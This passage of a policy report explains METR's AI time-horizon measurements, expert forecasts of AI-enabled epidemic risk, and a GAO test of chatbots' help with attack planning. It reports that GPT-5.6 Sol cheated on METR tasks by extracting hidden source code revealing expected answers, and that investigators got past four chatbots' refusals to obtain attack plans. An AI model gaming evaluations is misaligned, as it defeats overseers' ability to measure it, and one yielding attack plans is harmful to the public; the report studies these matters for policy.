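A few tasks can also change the result substantially. Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite but only 7 hours 11 minutes on the tasks that METR keeps private, mainly because it did very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The improvement lowered the horizon because the fitted curve was steeper without the few failures on easy tasks.

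METR also found a mistake in its method. Its software had penalised steep slopes, which made every curve too flat and raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models. METR corrected this on 3 March 2026, and the values for recent models fell by up to 20%. The change is small compared with the confidence intervals, but a value an official copied into a briefing in February would now be wrong.

The growth rate depends on where the trend line starts. METR's January figures gave three doubling times, and the last two columns here show what each would mean if growth continued from Opus 4.6's 12 hours:

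| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year | 50% horizon reaches a working month (167 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | Early 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | Mid-2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | Early 2027 |

Given the March correction, all three doubling times are probably slightly too short. The new tasks account for part of the apparent acceleration in the January release. They lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, so the trend line became steeper even though the models hadn't changed. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, nevertheless treated faster AI progress as the main news and said the current rate suggested a median of three years to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). The new tasks don't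 explain all of the acceleration, because the old task suite had already shown faster growth since 2024, with a doubling time of 109 days.

### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

By spring 2026 the best models were becoming too capable for METR's task suite to measure reliably. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, relaying a report by The Decoder, gives the model's horizon as "at least 16 hours" (interval 8.5 to 55 hours) and adds that only five tasks in the suite take people that long.

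OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) therefore calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
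| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these values robust. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work, which shows how little data remained after METR discarded the attempts that involved cheating.

METR still reached a conclusion that an official could use, judging that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It drew on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

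Popular articles can convey this kind of uncertainty. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* covered all three treatments and quoted METR's verdict. It compared the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

METR does not seem to have added a data point to the chart since May. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian described it as ending with Claude Mythos. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software from the same month, follows METR's advice by leaving out models with time horizons above 16 hours. It also calls its projected dates an extrapolation, not a forecast.

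### From METR's chart to the United Nations

In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues give both of METR's success rates in the chapter on current capabilities: 50% on software tasks of just over two hours and 80% on tasks of 25 minutes. In the chapter on the years to 2030, they use the 80% rate and warn that it is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professions. They add that the test tasks lack the incomplete information and teamwork of real projects. But the page of key developments omits the success rate for half-hour tasks and uses only the word "reliably", though few people would call a tool reliable if it failed one time in five.

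None of these passages gives a confidence interval. The values were also out of date when the report appeared in February 2026, because METR had published its Opus 4.5 result in December, after the evidence cut-off. The report's figure for the 50% success rate was less than half the newest one, while its figure for the 80% rate was almost the same.

In the executive summary of the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel cites "one study" that found that the length of "certain software tasks" leading systems can accomplish doubles every four to seven months. The study is almost certainly METR's, and the range matches its doubling times since 2023 and since 2019. The panel was right to tell governments that the finding comes from a single study and applies to certain software tasks. But the summary gives no success rate, so readers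 can't tell what "can accomplish" means.

The panel writes that, at this pace, AI agents will "soon" complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. How soon depends on the success rate, which the summary omits. Starting from Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the 50% horizon would reach a 40-hour week in 7 to 12 months. The 80% horizon, then about 70 minutes, would take between 20 months and three years to get there. The summary also doesn't mention that METR can no longer measure reliably beyond 16 hours, a warning METR had published about eight weeks earlier.

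The panel had little time to work through such details. Its co-chair Maria Ressa said at the UN press briefing on 1 July that the members had written the report in about a month and a half, using figures that ran through May. Bengio, the other co-chair, also said there that technical progress had been "doubling every few months according to some metrics". He was presenting a result about software tasks as a statement about technical progress in general. The press release from the UN (2026) omits the figure.

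Journalists then changed "length" to "complexity". According to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, the complexity of the tasks AI models can accomplish has been doubling every few months. Olivia Le Poidevin kept the range of four to seven months, but also wrote of "task complexity" and did not limit the claim to software. METR has never measured complexity, and a task that takes a person twice as long is not necessarily twice as complex.

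| Text | Success rate | Type of task | Interval for the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, chapters | 50% and 80% | Software | None |
| Bengio and colleagues, key developments | "Reliably" | Programming | None |
| UN panel, executive summary | None | "Certain software tasks" | None |
| Bengio at the UN briefing | None | None | None |
| Engadget | None | None | None |
| Le Poidevin | None | None | None |

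Unlike some other newspaper coverage, the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* kept the task type ("certain software engineering tasks"). It also kept the doubling time of seven months, but omitted the 80% success rate.

A speechwriter could fit most of this into one sentence: "On one organisation's software tests, the length of tasks that the best AI models succeed at half the time has doubled every four to seven months, but the tests can't reliably measure lengths beyond 16 hours."

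### What the number leaves out

METR has itself published many of the warnings against careless use of its time horizon measure. A five-hour horizon means that an AI agent has a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person five hours. The most common mistake is to think it means the agent can work alone for five hours. When the agent does complete such a task, it usually takes much less time than a person would.

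The result also applies mainly to software. Kwa reports similar time horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for computer work that depends on seeing the screen. If that ratio held for Opus 4.5, its horizon of almost five hours would fall to three to seven minutes on such work. The UN panel's summary moves from the software result to "significant implications across all industries" in one paragraph.

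Even within software, the tasks are tidier than most jobs. Each task is self-contained, and a computer can mark the answer. METR times people who have no background knowledge of the task, so they are more like new hires than people who know the project. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when scored on the overall quality of their work and not just on whether it passed automatic tests.

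Kwa adds that some work is worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time. He also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over, since the remaining failures may take people longer to fix.

Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The safety report highlights an increase from under 10 minutes to about half an hour. This falls largely within that range, so the gain in ability may be smaller than the increase suggests. However, Nguyen and Fithian's method mostly changes the estimates for older models. For the strongest models, its estimates are close to those from a simple logistic fit, and they don't dispute the exponential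 growth.

Other critics doubt that METR has enough data. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks in the original suite. These tasks' topics are public, so a developer could raise its score by training on similar material, even by accident. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* objects that the intervals for GPT-4 and the clearly better Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months later, overlap substantially. Kwa answers that models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than their separate intervals suggest. But he sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last.

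Extrapolating the trend adds further uncertainty. Jonas Moss argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that several growth curves fit the existing results about equally well but lead to very different futures. It is also unclear what a horizon of several months would mean, because people usually do projects of that length together and METR's tasks involve no collaboration.

So far, though, extrapolating the trend has underestimated progress more often than it has overestimated it. Early in 2026, the growth rate of the previous six years implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. By February, METR's estimate had reached about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her month-old forecasts for software already felt much too conservative.

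### Why it became the common reference

Most benchmark scores mean little to a minister, who can't tell whether a rise from 60% to 70% on a coding test is trivial or important. A time horizon of five hours is easier to understand because most people know roughly what a person can do in that time. Cotra calls the time horizon the most useful framework for making benchmark results intuitive. The main alternative, Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, covers more kinds of work because it combines many benchmarks, but its points have no everyday meaning.

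The series also covers an unusually long period. Most benchmarks soon saturate, but METR's tasks range from about a second to more than 20 hours, so one chart can compare GPT-2, from 2019, with the models of 2026. Over such a long period, an error in a single value has much less effect on the estimated doubling time. For example, thirteen doublings multiply the horizon by about 8,000. If the latest value were twice as high as it should be, there would really have been twelve doublings, and the doubling time would be only 8% longer. Over a single year with three doublings, the same error would make the doubling time 50% longer. The long-run trend is therefore much better evidence than the latest value or a claim that progress sped up in the last few months, though news coverage usually focuses on those.

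Few organisations have built a rival to METR's time horizon, because designing tasks and paying experts to do them is expensive. One of the METR paper's authors, replying to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said the team had made only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable error bars. AISI has since published its own trend for cyber tasks, which a later section covers.

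Press coverage probably helped as well. Nguyen and Fithian note that the *New York Times* called METR "the world's informal A.I. umpire" and compared its chart to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. They also say the chart helped encourage calls for slower AI development, including from Bengio and the American senator Bernie Sanders. Unlike a transistor count, however, a time horizon is a statistical estimate that depends on METR's choice of tasks and curve.

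METR is working on longer tasks, but they are hard to make. A 40-hour task would take each professional a full work week, and several would have to complete it successfully before METR could reliably estimate how long it takes. Until such tasks exist, officials assessing the newest models will have to extend METR's trend line beyond its last reliable measurement or use other evidence.

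## Expert forecasts presented as risk estimates

An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash by counting past crashes, but some dangers have no past cases to count. For example, there is no known epidemic that an attacker started with the help of AI. Counting also gives imprecise estimates for rare events. If fifty years pass without an event, the usual 95% upper limit on its yearly probability is still about 6%, and it takes about two hundred years without one to bring that limit down to 1.5%. Researchers therefore ask experts to estimate the probability, and a briefing can easily present their estimates as measurements.

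The problem is worse for biological weapons than for cyberattacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that experts on cyberattacks can draw on decades of breach reports and databases of software flaws. Experts on biological weapons have no such record, because almost nobody has attempted a sophisticated biological attack in modern times.

### How researchers elicit and combine forecasts

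Expert elicitation is a formal method of getting probabilities from experts and combining them. In a Delphi study, the experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and answer again. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), each expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the chance that the range contains the true value. Researchers ask for the extremes first to reduce overconfidence.

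Few people know both AI and biological weapons well, so *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, discusses two substitutes for subject experts: people who are good at forecasting in general, and AI models that simulate experts. The best human forecasters, known as superforecasters, have a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments.

The method of combining the answers can matter as much as the choice of experts. Suppose five experts put a yearly risk at 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 1% and 10%. The median is 0.3%, but the ordinary average is 2.3%, because the 10% answer outweighs all the others. Studies of rare events usually report the median, which limits the effect of a single extreme answer but also hides how worried some experts are.

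### The epidemic forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of how AI might change the risk of epidemics. The institute, which studies forecasting methods, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the probability that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The respondents then estimated it again under thirteen assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026.

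The median expert estimated the risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Superforecasters gave similar estimates, and several other assumptions raised the estimated risk by about as much.

An official could describe this one result in several accurate ways:

| Description | Without the capability | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the year | 0.3% | 1.5% |
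| Average gap between epidemics | About 330 years | About 67 years |
| Chance of at least one in ten years | About 3% | About 14% |
| Chance of none in the year | 99.7% | 98.5% |

The risk is five times as high, or 1.2 percentage points higher. As with Model K, the relative figure alone doesn't show how large the risk is. With at least 100,000 deaths in each epidemic, the increase means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, though "1.2 percentage points" sounds trivial. The ten-year figures come from $1-(1-p)^{10}$, where $p$ is the yearly probability. They hold only if the risk stays the same for a decade, and the experts forecast only 2028. A minister who gets both yearly probabilities, the year and the size of the epidemic can work out the other figures.

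Even "five times" doesn't necessarily describe how much a typical expert's estimate changed, because the median expert before the assumption and the median expert after it may be different people. Suppose one expert goes from 0.1% to 1.5%, another stays at 0.3%, and a third goes from 1% to 2%. The median rises fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, but the individual estimates changed by factors of 15, 1 and 2.

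TIME reported the study exclusively under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The experts had answered between December 2024 and February 2025, and most did not expect AI to reach the top team's level until after 2030. In April 2025, SecureBio reported that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it. TIME reasonably inferred its headline from the forecast and the test result, but the experts had made no prediction about today's AI. The inference also assumes that they would have kept to their earlier answers. In the story, TIME explained the forecast's condition and warned that rare events are hard to forecast.

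TIME's *In the Loop* (2025) compares the risk with that of "just a year ago", but the study compared two scenarios for 2028, one with the assumption and one without.

The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* also omits a condition from its finding on safeguards. It reports that the risk rises to 1.5% and that safeguards would bring it down to 0.4%. But the fall to 0.4% starts from 1.25%, the median forecast under a different assumption, that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus.

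The "safeguards" behind the 0.4% estimate also include a contentious policy that the abstract does not mention. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the estimate assumes that DNA-synthesis companies must screen their customers and orders, that AI developers protect their models against attempts to get round their refusals, and that the most advanced models stay proprietary. A legislator might support the first two and oppose a ban on releasing such models openly.

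Oddly, experts put the risk at 1.25% if half of non-experts could make influenza, but at 1.5% if AI merely did well on a test. They may have taken the test as a sign of much wider abilities, since it covers many viruses. Or people may not be able to reliably tell such small probabilities apart, in which case the difference between 0.3% and 0.4% means very little, and a briefing should claim no more than "close to baseline".

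### After the condition came true

A later survey offers a rough check on the jump to 1.5%. It accompanied the largest laboratory trial of AI's help to novices and was conducted after o3's result was public. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the answers of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their median estimate of the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, the same as the earlier study's baseline, even though AI had by then met the condition that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%.

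The later survey suggests that people react less strongly to an event once it has happened than they expected to when it seemed remote. It doesn't prove the earlier experts wrong, because the two surveys differed in other ways. The second panel had different members, some of whom may not have known about o3, and developers had added safeguards in the meantime. The definition of an outbreak was also slightly broader, with $1 trillion in damage as an alternative to 100,000 deaths. A briefing that still quotes "five times" should mention the later survey.

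The forecasters' estimates differed by much more than the changes that made headlines. The middle half of the 77 answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, so the upper end was two hundred times the lower. When 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. The range also narrowed considerably, which Parry and colleagues attribute to the trial's results and to the forecasters seeing each other's answers. Only the trial's results are new evidence about epidemics, so the narrower range may overstate how much the forecasters learned.

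### Conditions that drop out of a headline

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts when human-level AI would arrive. It set a demanding standard, that AI must outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert date is 2050, and superforecasters give 2047. Both dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, to which the experts gave a median probability of 80%.

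"The median expert gave an 80% chance that human-level AI will arrive this century and, if it does, expects it around 2050" is better than "Experts expect human-level AI by 2050", which leaves out the condition and changes the meaning. A forecaster who gave those two estimates would put the chance of arrival by 2050 at 80% × 50% = 40%, and so would think it less likely than not by then. Their unconditional median date would be some years later.

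In another of the panel's surveys, the wording of a question misled even the people who wrote it. The question asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of what had happened. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, and that everyone would recognise it if it happened, would answer 20% for rapid. So would a forecaster who is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 20% of the panel to call it rapid. The answer therefore isn't a probability of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after critics explained the error, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

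Summaries of forecasts can also omit the size of the harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, based on a survey in May and June 2026, reports as its headline finding that a "major AI-driven harm event" is more likely than not by 2050. The number of deaths that counts as major appears only in the survey question. In the institute's 2022 tournament, an AI catastrophe meant the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, and the median superforecaster put its probability by 2050 at 0.73%. An official who saw only the two probabilities might think that opinion had changed enormously.

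In the foreword to the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio writes that the report used new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to give policymakers more specific scenarios and forecasts. A scenario describes a possible future without giving its probability. In the executive summary, Bengio and colleagues present three scenarios for the years to 2030, calling it "plausible" that progress slows or levels off, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates dramatically. A minister can use these to check whether a policy would work in each case, but not to decide which case deserves the most money. A reader who wants probabilities has to look for them in the body of the report.

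### Words, numbers and strength of knowledge

Intelligence analysts found long before AI that people can use the same phrase to mean very different odds. In 1951, American analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the office that wrote such estimates, had meant a chance of about 65%. When he asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed on the phrase. In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, he proposed giving each phrase a fixed numerical range.

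Agencies later adopted such scales, but not the same one. These are the ranges of the climate panel, the American intelligence directive of 2015 and the British intelligence yardstick:

| Level | Climate panel | American intelligence | British intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Very likely" ("highly likely" in Britain) | 90–100% | 80–95% | 80–90% |
| "Likely" | 66–100% | 55–80% | 55–75% |
| Lowest term | "Exceptionally unlikely", 0–1% | "Almost no chance", 1–5% | "Remote chance", 0–5% |

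An undefined "very likely" in an AI safety report will mean different things to a climate official and an intelligence officer because their fields use different probability scales. These scales are also too coarse for rare disasters. On the British scale, an epidemic risk that rose fivefold, from 0.3% to 1.5%, would still be called a "remote chance".

Publishing a scale is not enough, because readers tend to ignore it. In a study published in 2014, David Budescu and colleagues showed sentences from climate reports to more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Readers took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the climate panel intended, interpreting "very likely" as less likely and "very unlikely" as more likely. Putting the numerical range beside the phrase in the sentence brought readers closer to the intended meaning. AI evaluators could do the same with little extra effort.

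A probability alone doesn't show how much evidence supports it. In *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026) recommend rating the strength of knowledge behind each probability as strong, moderate or weak. The rating depends on factors such as the quality of the data and how well the assumptions hold up. They also suggest giving a range when a single figure would be too precise. An assessor who says "between 25% and 50%" believes the event is at least as likely as getting two heads in two coin flips, and no more likely than getting heads in a single flip.

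Wilson and colleagues explain that a careful assessment with little data can be better work than a careless one with plenty. The epidemic forecast is an example. A minister could honestly be told: "Half of 46 experts put the chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3% or less. The evidence behind these estimates is weak, and similar experts have differed by a factor of two hundred." Wilson and colleagues propose a report card to set out such judgements, but acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether it helps readers.

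### Risk models built from test scores

Forecasters can also estimate the parts of a risk, and a risk model then combines their estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how SaferAI, a French non-profit, does this. The modellers break an attack into steps and pair each uncertain quantity with an indicator of AI ability, such as a benchmark score. Human experts in a Delphi study, and AI models that simulate experts, then estimate each quantity at several levels of its indicator. When a new AI model comes out, the modellers can use its scores to update the risk estimate.

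SaferAI applied the method to cyber misuse in a companion report with nine models of different attacks. They rely on the benchmarks Cybench and BountyBench, and estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, how often each attacks, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. The expected yearly harm is roughly

$$H = N \times f \times p \times D$$

Suppose 50 criminal groups each launch 4 attacks a year, 10% of attacks succeed, and each successful attack does $1 million in damage. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If experts judge that a model with Model K's score would raise the number of attacks to 6 per group and the success rate to 15%, the expected harm rises to $45 million a year.

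None of these quantities is known exactly, so a Monte Carlo simulation draws each one at random from the experts' range, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. If each of the four could be three times too high or too low, the product could be off by a factor of about nine when the errors are independent, or 81 when the same misjudgement affects all four, for instance because the experts overrate criminals in general. The estimated increase is more reliable than the total, because an error in the number of groups or the cost of an attack affects both sides of the comparison equally.

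*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a simpler model for biology, based on historical cases, expert elicitation and comparisons with similar events. It assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and that it also makes a significant difference in a study of attack planning. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. This would mean about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies about two million deaths if the epidemic happens.

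| Estimate | Assumed capability | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI matches top virologists on a test | 0.3% → 1.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 0.3% → 1.25% |
| Parry and colleagues | 25% of novices with AI finish the core laboratory tasks, against 5% without | 0.3% → 0.7% |
| Parry and colleagues | 50% of novices with AI finish them | 0.3% → 1.3% |
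| *Dual-Use AI Capabilities* | 10% more undergraduates can make a complex pathogen | 0.1% → 0.6% |

Greater skill among novices need not raise the risk in proportion. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, five times as many successful novices only about doubled the median risk estimate. The answers fit a simple model in which novices account for 0.1 percentage points of the 0.3% baseline risk, and trained scientists, states and accidents account for the rest. Multiplying the novices' share by five gives a total of 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7%, and multiplying it by ten gives 1.2%, close to the survey's 1.3%. Reporting a fivefold uplift in a trial as a fivefold increase in the risk of an epidemic would ignore the other sources of risk.

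The five estimates of the risk once AI has the capability differ by at most a factor of three. This agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the estimates use different definitions of the harm and come from a small community of researchers who read each other's work.

Risk models let a critic dispute one quantity without rejecting the whole result. Their weak point is the link between a test score and an attacker's success, which experts still have to judge. Simulating the experts makes these judgments cheaper but not more accurate. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* found the close correlation between simulated and human estimates promising. But correlated estimates can still differ in size, since a simulated expert that always gave ten times the human answer would correlate perfectly. Participants also noted that groups of human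 experts disagree with each other, so it isn't clear what the simulations should match.

### The dispute over reliability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Parts of their argument also apply to epidemics. Both later contributed to the second International AI Safety Report, Narayanan as a senior adviser and Kapoor as a writer.

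One objection to basing policy on these forecasts is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a reason they can examine, especially when some people bear most of the burden, as developers of open models would if a government banned their release. An unexplained "10%" is not such a reason. The usual reply is that inaction also exposes people to a risk they didn't choose, and that a government that calls the risk negligible is also making a forecast, just without a number. That's fair, but it supports explaining forecasts better rather than trusting unexplained ones.

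Narayanan and Kapoor then consider how someone could justify a probability to a sceptic. They argue that past cases can't justify one, because nothing resembles extinction by AI closely enough, and that theory can't either. Astronomers can use thousands of smaller impacts to work out how frequency falls with size, and so estimate the risk from a huge asteroid they have never observed, but nobody has a comparable law for AI. Their argument is weaker for epidemics, because there have been natural pandemics and laboratory accidents, and trials with novices can measure at least one step of an attack.

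Forecasters are left with personal judgement, which varies widely. After participants in the institute's 2022 tournament had spent months trying to persuade each other, the median AI expert still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor find the forecasters' written reasons no more rigorous than ordinary speculation. Defenders of forecasting answer that disagreement is a reason to publish the full range of estimates, and that a doubling of a panel's estimate after some event is informative even if the estimate itself is wrong.

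Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a good track record could settle which forecaster to believe. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports less than 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, their forecasts differ for only one event in a hundred, and then only slightly. By Narayanan and Kapoor's calculation, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another.

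That result depends on the mix of questions. Someone who gives each of a thousand unrelated rare events a 1% chance expects about ten of them to happen. If none does, the overestimate is obvious. Testing forecasters on many rare events would therefore catch this fault, though it wouldn't show that their skill carries over to AI.

Forecasters' track records are mixed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025, and finds superforecasters and subject experts about equally accurate. This is at odds with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that forecasting experts deserve more trust than subject experts. In the survey on the laboratory trial, however, superforecasters did better. They expected 16% of novices with AI to finish, while virologists expected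 40%, and the true figure was 5%.

The next premise is that estimates of extinction risk are probably too high, for two reasons. First, people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting. Second, one popular scoring rule gives an unlimited penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does best to report a figure from the upper part of their range. The first reason is plausible, but the second is weaker because, as Narayanan and Kapoor explain in a footnote, the rule rewards reporting the average of one's beliefs. That average is higher than the median when a small chance of a very high risk pulls it up, and it is also the right figure for calculating expected harm.

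One essay on AI risk estimates concludes that governments should choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and are useful even if the risk is negligible. A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary, and policies should also work if the risk is high.

Part of this dispute disappears when the forecasts are used to make a specific decision. A researcher quoted in the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, proposes first settling how high a probability would have to be to change what a government does. Suppose a measure would halve the risk of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities* values 10,000 deaths at $120 billion, so such an epidemic would cost $1.2 trillion. If the measure costs $100 million a year, it pays for itself at any yearly risk above about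 0.02%. At $5 billion a year, the risk must exceed about 0.8%, and at $20 billion, about 3.3%. Whether the true risk is 0.3% or 1.5%, the $100 million measure is worthwhile and the $20 billion one isn't, so a minister needs to know which forecast is right only when considering the $5 billion measure.

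## Two United States government tests: attack planning and DeepSeek

Forecasters have to guess how much AI would help an attacker. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the United States Congress, posed as ordinary users and tried to plan attacks with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They got usable information from all four. Several months earlier, CAISI had compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. A few tests can show that a danger exists, but showing that one country's models are safer than another's requires a different kind of evidence.

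### GAO's four tests

Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat from New Hampshire, requested the study. She asked how people could misuse commercial AI tools in ways that threaten national security and the economy, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). House members had watched a closed-door demonstration of AI without safeguards in April, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), but Hassan's request produced a written report that outsiders can examine.

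GAO picked the four platforms from survey and web-traffic data, according to the trade publication MeriTalk (2026). It randomly assigned two of them to a test on planning a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to a test on planning an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It tested each platform once, without telling the companies.

The summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes the result as "feasible information that could assist a malicious actor". Every platform at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators got past these safeguards each time, and no test took more than 12 hours. GAO says the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Its summary lists one plan to attack the grid with a drone and one with firearms, although FedScoop reported two drone plans.

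The investigators then checked the information through research, site visits and interviews with experts. Kevin Walsh, the GAO director who led the work, said in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* that in one interview a bomb squad commander looked at the instructions and confirmed that the device would detonate. Other details were wrong. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) mentions misplaced roads and high walls that would have hidden the targets, and IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) mentions an attack date that did not match any scheduled event. For safety, GAO changed some of its checks and left some instructions untested. It called the plans "largely viable" but did not claim that an attack would succeed.

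GAO withheld the prompts, the methods of getting past safeguards and the instructions for the attacks, and it did not say which platform had produced which result. Withholding the methods is easy to justify, since publishing them would help attackers. But withholding the names leaves customers and regulators unable to tell which company has the more serious problem. Walsh told Cybernews that there had been "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release the report.

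GAO dated the report 16 October 2026 and released it on 18 November, about six months after the tests. AISI, by contrast, has published results on new models within days or weeks. By the time Congress could read GAO's findings, Google was able to reply that they concerned earlier models.

### What the platforms contributed

The investigators assembled the plans from the platforms' responses, and MeriTalk reports that they also drew on outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate what ChatGPT had supplied from what came from the investigators, outside research or GAO's own analysis. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and replied that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

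GAO's reply answers part of the complaint. If a platform supplied bomb instructions that an expert judged workable, it gave dangerous help, regardless of who assembled the rest of the plan. But a plan that is viable only because a trained investigator corrected it is weaker evidence about what an untrained person could do. GAO could have settled the matter by marking which parts of each plan came from the platform and having experts judge those parts separately.

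The larger gap is that GAO had no baseline. It acknowledged that the details "were not novel" and that many were available on the internet. It saw the danger in speed, writing that AI had completed in hours plans that "could have taken weeks or months". But GAO did not time a team that had only the internet, so "weeks or months" is an estimate, although GAO put it beside results its investigators observed in its summary. When Anthropic pointed out that the tests therefore did not measure uplift, GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its study.

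RAND's 2024 exercise had such a baseline and found no measurable advantage from AI, though with much older models. GAO could have added one with just four more attempts, using only the internet and the same 12-hour limit. If GAO was right that the work takes weeks without AI, all four should have failed. Four successes in four attempts with AI and none in four without it would be a statistically significant difference. If AI made no difference, a split that extreme would occur by chance only about 3% of the time (2 in 70).

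### Can it happen, and how often?

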